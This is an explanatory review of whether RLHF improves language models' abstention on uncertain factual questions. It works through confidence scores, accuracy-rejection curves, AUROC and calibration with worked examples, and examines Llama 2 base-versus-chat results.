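# Does RLHF improve language models' abstention on uncertain factual questions?

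## RLHF, abstention and confidence: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of several replies is best. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Abstention means withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong. A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell them apart.

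*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model answering a question about a cancer drug, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Given identical instructions, the model sometimes gives the correct target, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D, a different mutation. Its answers vary because it draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. Someone who asks once therefore gets a right or wrong answer by chance, unless the system withholds its answer.

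Whether a model should withhold an answer depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) set the penalty with a number τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and a withheld one scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − τ on average, so the model should answer only when p is larger than τ. A model that is right about Sotorasib six times in ten should answer when τ is 0.5 and withhold when τ is 0.85.

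The rule needs an estimate of p, which RLHF might improve or worsen. RLHF may also raise a model's accuracy, even if the model never abstains. To abstain on the right questions, a system needs a separate ability, which is to rank its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence. Calibration is different again, and means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

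### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. After a trivia question, it may write the answer or more trivia questions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good replies. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

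The contractors then ranked between four and nine model replies to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single score r(x, y). For each pair in which people preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

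where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores correspond to an even chance that a person prefers either reply; a lead of 2 points corresponds to a chance of about 88%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The SFT model writes a reply to each of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. What it maximises, on average over prompts and replies, is

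$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

π(y | x) is the probability that a model assigns to reply y given prompt x, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd replies that the reward model overrates. The InstructGPT models also received some training on ordinary text, to limit declines in performance on other tasks.

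This procedure rewards truth only to the extent that the people comparing replies prefer true ones. The reward model scores "I don't know" by predicting how people would rate it, and no term in the reward compares the language model's confidence with its accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

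Later methods change parts of the recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Its starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution: multiply the old probability of each reply by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward of a reply in terms of how far the model has raised or lowered its probability. The rescaling term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two replies to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to pairs of replies:

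$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. DPO learns from the same kind of human comparisons as RLHF and, in theory, aims at the same result. Both are commonly called "preference optimisation".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) departs further from RLHF because it doesn't use human preferences. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward model with a program that gives 10 points for a correct reply and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were math problems and instructions that a program could check had been followed, with no trivia questions. Under this reward, admitting ignorance scores the same as making a mistake. Terven and colleagues point out that this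 kind of scoring rule encourages guessing, since any chance of being right is better than leaving the question blank.

The phrase "the effect of RLHF" is hard to interpret because many studies compare a base model with the finished chat model, and the difference between those two includes SFT, which Rafailov and colleagues list as the usual first phase of RLHF. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compares base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 in this way. It includes a model with SFT alone, Vicuna, but only in its tests of unsafe replies, so its results on factual questions cannot show which training stage caused any difference between the versions.

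Releases with a checkpoint for every training stage allow a cleaner comparison. Tülu 3, for example, includes versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the largest Tülu 3 model scored 55.7% after SFT, 55.4% after DPO and 55.5% after RLVR, so the later stages left the number of right answers almost unchanged. These scores don't measure whether those stages changed the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

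### Declining in words and filtering from outside

Verbal abstention, in which the model declines to answer in its reply, is one of two places where a system can withhold an answer. Some prompts invite it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the instruction "If you don't know the answer, just return 'I don't know'". Ouyang and colleagues similarly told their models to reply "I have no comment" when they were not certain. The models trained with reinforcement learning tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 did this less well.

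A confidence filter works outside the model, which always produces an answer. A separate calculation scores the answer, and the system shows it only if the score exceeds a threshold. Terven and colleagues built two systems from Qwen3-14B, one trained to reply with either an answer or "IDK" and one that used a confidence filter. For the filtered system, they left the model unchanged and released an answer only when its estimated probability of being correct was above a threshold, τ.

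An operator can adjust a filter's threshold at any time to balance the number of answers against the number of errors, while a model that has learned to decline determines in each reply whether to answer. RLHF could also make a model less likely to write "I don't know" while leaving its internal probabilities useful to a filter, or the reverse. Evidence about written refusals is therefore not enough to determine how well a filter would work.

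The reasons for withholding an answer also differ. A model that gets sotorasib's target wrong lacks a fact that a better model or a search could supply. Neither could answer "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?", which Tomani and colleagues give as an example of an unanswerable question. Other questions leave out information that the person asking would need to supply, such as which of two people with the same name they mean.

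A method that works for unknown facts may fail on unanswerable questions. Repeated sampling reveals doubt only if the answers vary, and a model can accept a false premise in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues excluded unanswerable questions from one of their question sets because those questions were designed to induce mistakes and did not cause the arbitrary variation that the method detects. The main case to consider for RLHF and abstention is the unknown fact, where a correct answer exists and a grader can check it.

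### Scores for confidence

A filter is only as good as its score. The cheapest score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns as it writes. For a reply s made of tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_L$, the sequence log-likelihood is

$$\log p(s_1\mid x) + \log p(s_2\mid x, s_1) + \cdots + \log p(s_L\mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{L-1})$$

where each term is the logarithm of one token's probability, given the question x and the tokens already written. The sum equals log p(s | x), the logarithm of the probability of the whole reply. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer has probability 0.68 and a log-likelihood of −0.38 (all logarithms here are natural ones). Long replies score lower simply because they multiply more numbers below one. Many researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, a correction that, according to Farquhar and colleagues, has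 had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

Log-likelihood looks at one reply. Predictive entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the replies the model could have written:

$$H(Y\mid x) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x)$$

There are too many possible replies to list, so Tomani and colleagues estimate entropy by drawing N samples and averaging −log p(s | x) over them. High entropy means low confidence, and a filter withholds the answers with the highest entropy.

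Entropy over exact wordings has an obvious defect. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different replies, although a model that wavers between them has no doubt about the capital of France. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove this defect. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes entropy over the groups:

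$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. In the paper's example, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if each wording is counted separately and 0.33 if the first two are grouped.

When token probabilities are not available, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each group in place of P(c | x), and find that this works about as well. Suppose that ten sampled answers to the Sotorasib question fall into three meanings:

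| Meaning | Samples | Share P | −P log P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR, another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.90 |

If the six correct answers came in three wordings, used three times, twice and once, and each wrong answer came in only one, the entropy over wordings would be 1.50. If nine samples give KRAS G12C and one gives KRAS G12D, there are only two meanings, and semantic entropy falls to 0.33. It is zero, the best possible score, if all ten samples agree, even if they all give the wrong answer, KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy therefore detects arbitrary errors but not errors that the model repeats every time.

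The grouping step can also fail. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to classify whether one answer implies another, and its output matched their own labels in 92.7% of cases on trivia questions. Farquhar and colleagues report a failure on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the method counted the difference as uncertainty. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it does not need to check whether one answer implies another.

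Semantic entropy also has more than one formula. Tomani and colleagues use an approximation from Kuhn and colleagues that averages −log P(c | x) over the groups with equal weight, however rare a group is. If P(c | x) is simply each group's share of the sampled answers, this formula gives 1.20 for a nine-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split, so the more consistent model looks less certain. Weighting each group by its probability gives 0.33 and 0.69. Neither paper computes its main results from simple shares, so the example does not show that their rankings are wrong, but semantic entropy values from different papers are not interchangeable.

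One can also ask the model about its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, repeat the question, add the model's answer after the words "Proposed Answer:", and continue with "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False The proposed answer is:". The probability that the model gives to the "True" option is the score, P(True). *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a single word and normalises over the two options:

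$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", the score is 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Performance on short answers improved when they first showed the model five of its own sampled answers and then asked about one of them. They also trained a separate score, P(IK), which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer it correctly.

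Stated confidence can be measured without access to the model's probabilities, because the model writes its confidence in a reply. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ask the model for a number ("Provide the probability that your guess is correct"), either with the answer or in a second step. They also ask for a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and convert each phrase into a probability using a survey of 123 people. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this conversion by printing a range beside each of ten phrases, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely".

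A model's stated confidence can depend on how one asks for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tests this on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash by holding the answers fixed and asking once for the probability of being right and once for the probability of being wrong. Stated confidence may also vary too little to be useful. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether they are right or not, so a confidence threshold does little to filter out wrong answers.

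Tomani and colleagues add a score called In-Dialogue Uncertainty, which they compute without asking the model about its confidence, by counting hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in the reply. Like verbal abstention, the score is based on the model's own language, but the decision to abstain depends on an outside threshold.

### The question sets

Tests of these scores use short questions with known answers. TriviaQA contains about 650,000 question-answer pairs gathered by trivia enthusiasts. Natural Questions consists of real Google Search queries, and its open version, NQ-Open, keeps those that can be answered without a source text. PopQA covers people, works and places that range from famous to obscure, so it helps find facts a model has only partly learned. SciQA covers scholarly knowledge and is distinct from SciQ, a set of science exam questions that Tian and colleagues use.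 OpenAI's SimpleQA contains short questions with a single settled answer, and each reply is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

That third grade is less common than one might expect. Tomani and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer, so "I don't know" counts as wrong. Under this rule, a chat model that declines more often than its base model would lose accuracy, even if it declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong. Strict matching also rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. In a sample of 100 TriviaQA questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* had to correct the grades of four answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5 that were right but had been marked wrong. It also dropped one question, on the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed.

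## How accuracy-rejection curves work and what raises them

An accuracy-rejection curve plots how accurate a system's remaining answers are as a confidence filter withholds more of them. Drawing one requires a set of questions with known answers and, for each question, the model's answer, a grade and a confidence score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
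2. Compute the accuracy of the full set.
3. Withhold the least confident answer and compute the accuracy of the rest.
4. Repeat step 3 until one answer remains.

Suppose that a model answers ten questions before some further training and again afterwards. With C for a correct answer, W for a wrong one and the most confident answer first, the results are CCCWCWCWCW before training and CCCCCWCCWC after it. These are all the points on the two curves:

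| Answers withheld | Coverage | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 30% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mean | | 0.782 | 0.914 |

Each curve starts at the model's accuracy when no answers are withheld. Withholding answers usually raises accuracy but can also lower it. After training, for example, the least confident answer happens to be correct, so withholding it reduces accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78.

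The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) reduces the whole curve to one number. In its simplest form, it is the mean accuracy over the ten cut-offs, which is 0.782 before training and 0.914 after. *CUSP* (2026) instead joins neighbouring points with straight lines and stops at the last real point, which would give 0.702 and 0.824 here. *PredictaBoard* (2025) extends every curve to 100% accuracy at 100% rejection, which would give 0.802 and 0.924. These differences almost disappear with thousands of questions.

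Many researchers plot the same information as selective risk (the error rate among released answers) against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the mean error rate over all cut-offs, so lower is better. Its AURC fell from 0.218 before training to 0.086 after it. However, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) uses the same abbreviation for the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better.

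Researchers studied how to raise accuracy by declining to answer long before language models existed. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions to find the best system. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for rejection and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learning system can achieve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks that classify images.

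### Accuracy and ranking

Accuracy among the answers that pass a confidence filter can rise because the model gets more questions right or because its confidence score better separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures only the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

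Before training, six of the ten answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 18 of them, so AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. After training, eight answers are correct and two are wrong, which makes 16 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 of them, so AUROC is still 0.75. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.782 to 0.914, even though the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones did not improve.

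The area could rise even if training destroyed the ranking altogether. Withholding answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so the trained model's expected accuracy would be 0.8 at every cut-off. The mean would also be 0.8, which is still above the original 0.782.

Tomani and colleagues take a higher AUARC as a sign of a more effective uncertainty measure. This is reasonable when researchers compare several uncertainty scores on the same answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv made such a comparison on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% when their filter used the network's highest output probability and more than 20% when it used the variation between repeated runs with parts of the network switched off. When training also changes the answers, a higher AUARC doesn't necessarily mean a better uncertainty score.

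The same thing happens with real language models. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and used no human preferences. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, including many in which AUROC fell.

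One possible remedy is to compare each curve with the best curve that the model's accuracy allows. An ideal score would place every correct answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the resulting ceiling for a model with starting accuracy a at coverage c:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

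At 80% coverage, training raises the ceiling from 0.75 to 1 and the actual accuracy from 0.625 to 0.875. Averaged over the ten cut-offs, the ceiling rises from 0.887 to 0.969, and the gap between ceiling and curve shrinks from 0.105 to 0.055. AUROC has not changed, so the smaller gap is not evidence of better ranking. Subtracting the ceiling does not fully remove the effect of accuracy, a problem that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) also describe in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

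Traub and colleagues propose a different area, AUGRC. At each cut-off, they divide the number of wrong answers released by the number of all questions, including those that the filter withheld. The average over cut-offs then depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

For the ten questions, this is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 before training and 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 after it. AUROC is 0.75 both times, so the whole improvement comes from accuracy. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes a related measure, the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. When answers are either right or wrong, the ratio equals twice the AUROC minus one, so it is 0.5 before and after training.

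### Where the errors fall

The usual area also depends on how high the most confident errors rank, which neither accuracy nor AUROC measures. The order WCCCCCCWWW has six correct answers and an AUROC of 0.75, like the model before training. But its mean accuracy over the ten cut-offs is 0.642 instead of 0.782, because the most confident answer is wrong and remains in the released set at every cut-off.

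Luo and colleagues write the area as a weighted sum over errors, which makes each error's effect easy to calculate. With ten questions, an error in the most confident answer adds 0.293 to AURC, about 29 times the 0.01 added by an error in the least confident answer.

This weighting can reverse a comparison. Traub and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in which AURC favours a method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking. A few confident errors, out of 446 in all, raised the other method's AURC. The images in question were ambiguous or mislabelled. Factual question sets probably have the same weakness. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording will often do so when the model has high confidence, where grading mistakes affect the area most.

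AUROC can also be misleading. Suppose training corrects only the least confident answer in the original list and leaves every score unchanged, so that CCCWCWCWCW becomes CCCWCWCWCC. Accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and no released set becomes less accurate. But AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.57, because an error that was easy to filter out is now a correct answer with a lower score than all three remaining errors. AUROC can therefore drop after training even when the filter works as well as before at every coverage below 100%.

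### Calibration and temperature scaling

Everything so far depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that a confidence score for this purpose needs to provide a ranking, not true probabilities. Calibration concerns the values themselves. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

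$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\big|$$

where n is the number of answers and $n_b$ the number in bin b. An ECE of 0 means that the two agree in every bin.

Suppose the ten answers before training have confidence scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.48, 0.44, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.32. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, the upper five answers have an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.8, and the lower five have 0.4 for both, so ECE is 0. This result depends on the choice of bins. Ten narrower bins would give a higher ECE because each would hold only a few answers.

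If the ten scores are changed to run from 0.99 for the most confident answer down to 0.90 for the least, in steps of 0.01 and in the same order as before, the filter still withholds the same answers in the same sequence. The accuracy-rejection curve, its area and AUROC therefore don't change. But average confidence is now 0.945, while accuracy is still 0.6. All ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.345. An accuracy-rejection curve therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated.

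Good calibration does not guarantee a good accuracy-rejection curve. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of 0. But its scores are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 and a filter can only withhold answers at random. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective prediction.

Developers often correct over- or underconfidence after training with temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option before it converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, which developers fit on questions with known answers:

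$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of option j. A T above 1 lowers the highest probability, and a T below 1 raises it. With two options, such as the "True" and "False" of P(True), changing T does not change how questions rank by confidence in "True", so the accuracy-rejection curve stays the same and only the calibration changes.

With more options, changing T can change the order in which the filter withholds questions. For example, the leading option might have a single rival one point behind on one question, and five rivals, each three points behind, on another. At T = 1, the leading options have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.80, so the filter withholds the first question first. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.47, so it withholds the second question first.

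Rabanser and Papernot say that such reordering can bring small improvements. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, temperature scaling consistently reduced ECE but left the gap between the curve and its ceiling largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed which answers ranked highest. The argument about order applies to any confidence score, but they ran their main tests on image classifiers, so these effects may differ in size for language models that write free text.

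Some calibration corrections can make a filter worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all scores within an interval with one value. This can improve calibration, but it creates ties, and the filter cannot rank the tied answers.

### When an answer is worth giving

Calibration becomes important once a system has to decide whether to answer a particular question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

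$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. This is the average score under the rule that Terven and colleagues use, so under their rule, too, answering raises the score only if p is larger than t.

At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so "I don't know" is better. An answer with an 80% chance scores +0.2. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

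In the ten-question example, putting the scores on the wrong scale lowers the total without changing the accuracy-rejection curve. With the original scores and t = 0.75, the system releases the three answers with confidence above 0.75. All three are correct, so it earns 3 points. The squeezed scores are all at least 0.90, so the system releases all ten answers. The six correct answers earn 6 points and the four errors lose 12, for a total of −6, which is worse than declining every question.

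The curve does not reveal the problem because researchers set each cut-off by position in the ranking ("withhold the lowest 70%"), without needing to know what a score of 0.90 means. A deployed system receives one question at a time and has to compare each score with a fixed threshold. *CUSP* accordingly describes AUARC as an offline measure that does not by itself demonstrate a working abstention policy.

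However, the requirement is weaker than full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a score that is badly wrong far from the threshold can still lead to the right one.

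An operator who has questions with known answers can also find a suitable cut-off without calibrating the scores. On the squeezed scale, a cut-off of 0.965 releases the same three answers as 0.75 did on the original scale. Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this idea into an algorithm that takes a maximum error rate from the user and searches a labelled sample for a cut-off that keeps the true error rate below it with a chosen probability. On ImageNet, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the network answered almost 60% of the time (the network was allowed five guesses per image). The guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Further training can change the scale of the scores, so an operator would have to choose the cut-off again after each round.

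### Comparing a model before and after training

If a comparison reports only the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, readers can't tell whether training improved the answers, the ranking or both, so *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) also reports starting accuracy. AUROC adds a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, and a calibration measure shows how closely stated probabilities match actual accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It can't replace these two measures because it improves with both better separation and better calibration.

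A fair comparison should also give the risk at equal coverage. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model answers only 0.05% of all questions incorrectly, against 8% for the other, but it also answers only 4.95% correctly, against 72%. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the less cautious model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

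Using the same confidence threshold for both models does not solve this problem. Suppose that the ten-question model had the original, well-calibrated scores before training, and that training left it overconfident, with scores running from 0.99 down to 0.90:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.145 |
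| Risk at 50% coverage | 0.20 | 0 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.75 | 30% | 100% |
| Risk at a threshold of 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 |

When each model gives only its five most confident answers, one of the original model's answers is wrong and none of the trained model's are. At a fixed threshold of 0.75, however, the error rate rises from 0 to 20% after training, because the trained model answers all ten questions and the original answers only three. An operator who kept that threshold would see more errors after training, even though a new threshold would give fewer errors than before at the same coverage.

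One can also compare coverage at a fixed error rate, as *PredictaBoard* does at 5%, 10% and 20%. If at most 20% of released answers may be wrong, the model can release five of its ten answers before training and all ten after it. This comparison is often closer to what an operator wants to know.

Risk at equal coverage still combines the effects of better answers and better ranking, which Zhang and colleagues separate with their own formula. Estimates of this risk also become less precise as coverage falls. In a test of 2,000 questions, 10% coverage leaves 200 answers. If 90% of them are right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for the same accuracy over the full set. A small difference between two curves at low coverage may therefore be due to chance.

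A model that declines in words gives one pair of coverage and risk values rather than a curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the confidence filter until it answers the same share of questions as that model, then compare the two error rates.

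## Llama 2 before and after RLHF: the direct comparison

In April 2024, Tomani and colleagues at Meta and the Technical University of Munich published accuracy-rejection curves for Llama 2 without RLHF (the base models) and with it (the chat models). Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that RLHF changes the probabilities a model assigns but preserves how well those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this conclusion better than the stronger claim that RLHF improves abstention.

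The table covers five question sets, although the text mentions nine. TriviaQA and SciQA test what a model can recall unaided, so they are the most relevant to uncertain factual questions. CoQA has questions about a supplied passage, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, and GSM8K has school maths problems. A reply counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The confidence scores are semantic entropy, predictive entropy, the log-likelihood of a single reply and the number of hedge words. All four are computed from ordinary replies, without a special prompt or extra training, so they suit a chat system.

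### How well confidence ranked the answers

These are the AUROC values for the three scores based on probabilities, with means over the five sets:

| Question set | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF | Predictive entropy, base | Predictive entropy, RLHF | Single-answer likelihood, base | Single-answer likelihood, RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
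| SciQA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| CoQA | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| StrategyQA | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The mean score for semantic entropy barely changes because large gains and losses on individual datasets offset each other. The score rises by 0.07 on TriviaQA and falls by 0.11 on CoQA. It improves from near chance on StrategyQA and stays slightly below chance on GSM8K with both models.

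On questions that require a model to recall facts, performance therefore improved clearly on TriviaQA and barely changed on SciQA. It fell sharply on CoQA, but those questions come with a supporting passage, so a wrong answer may come from misreading rather than missing knowledge. The drop is still evidence against any general claim that RLHF makes a model better at recognizing its own errors.

### Why single-answer likelihood gained most

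Single-answer likelihood improves on all five sets, rising from 0.61 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, and its average gain is far larger than that of either entropy. Tomani and colleagues do not explain the larger gain, but the number of replies each measure uses may be part of the reason. By their definitions, single-answer likelihood is measured on one reply, and predictive entropy averages the same quantity over several sampled replies.

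In the base model, this averaging raises AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.61 to 0.76, so the likelihood of a single reply must vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. In the RLHF model, averaging adds only 0.02, which means the likelihood of a single reply predicts correctness almost as well as the average does.

A plausible reason is that RLHF makes replies more uniform. In the 70-billion-parameter models, Tomani and colleagues found lower predictive entropy after RLHF and fewer distinct meanings among the sampled replies. If a chat model phrases its answers similarly each time, a reply's likelihood depends less on its wording and more on the fact it states. On this reading, RLHF made a crude score less noisy without necessarily improving the model's ability to recognize when its answers are correct.

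Answer length may also have contributed. Tomani and colleagues do not correct likelihood for length, so a base model that gives an answer and then keeps writing gets a worse score for the extra text. For wrong answers to the answerable questions in SelfAware, a separate question set, the average negative log-likelihood was 25.3 for the base model and 11.2 for the RLHF model.

Long outputs seem to make likelihood less useful. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) tested two base models and grouped the results by output length. For sequence probability, the prediction rejection ratio (1 for a perfect ranking) fell from 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 on outputs longer than 210 characters. For semantic entropy, it fell less, from 0.64 to 0.44. However, the groups also differ in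 task, since multiple-choice answers are short and summaries are long, so length may not be the only cause.

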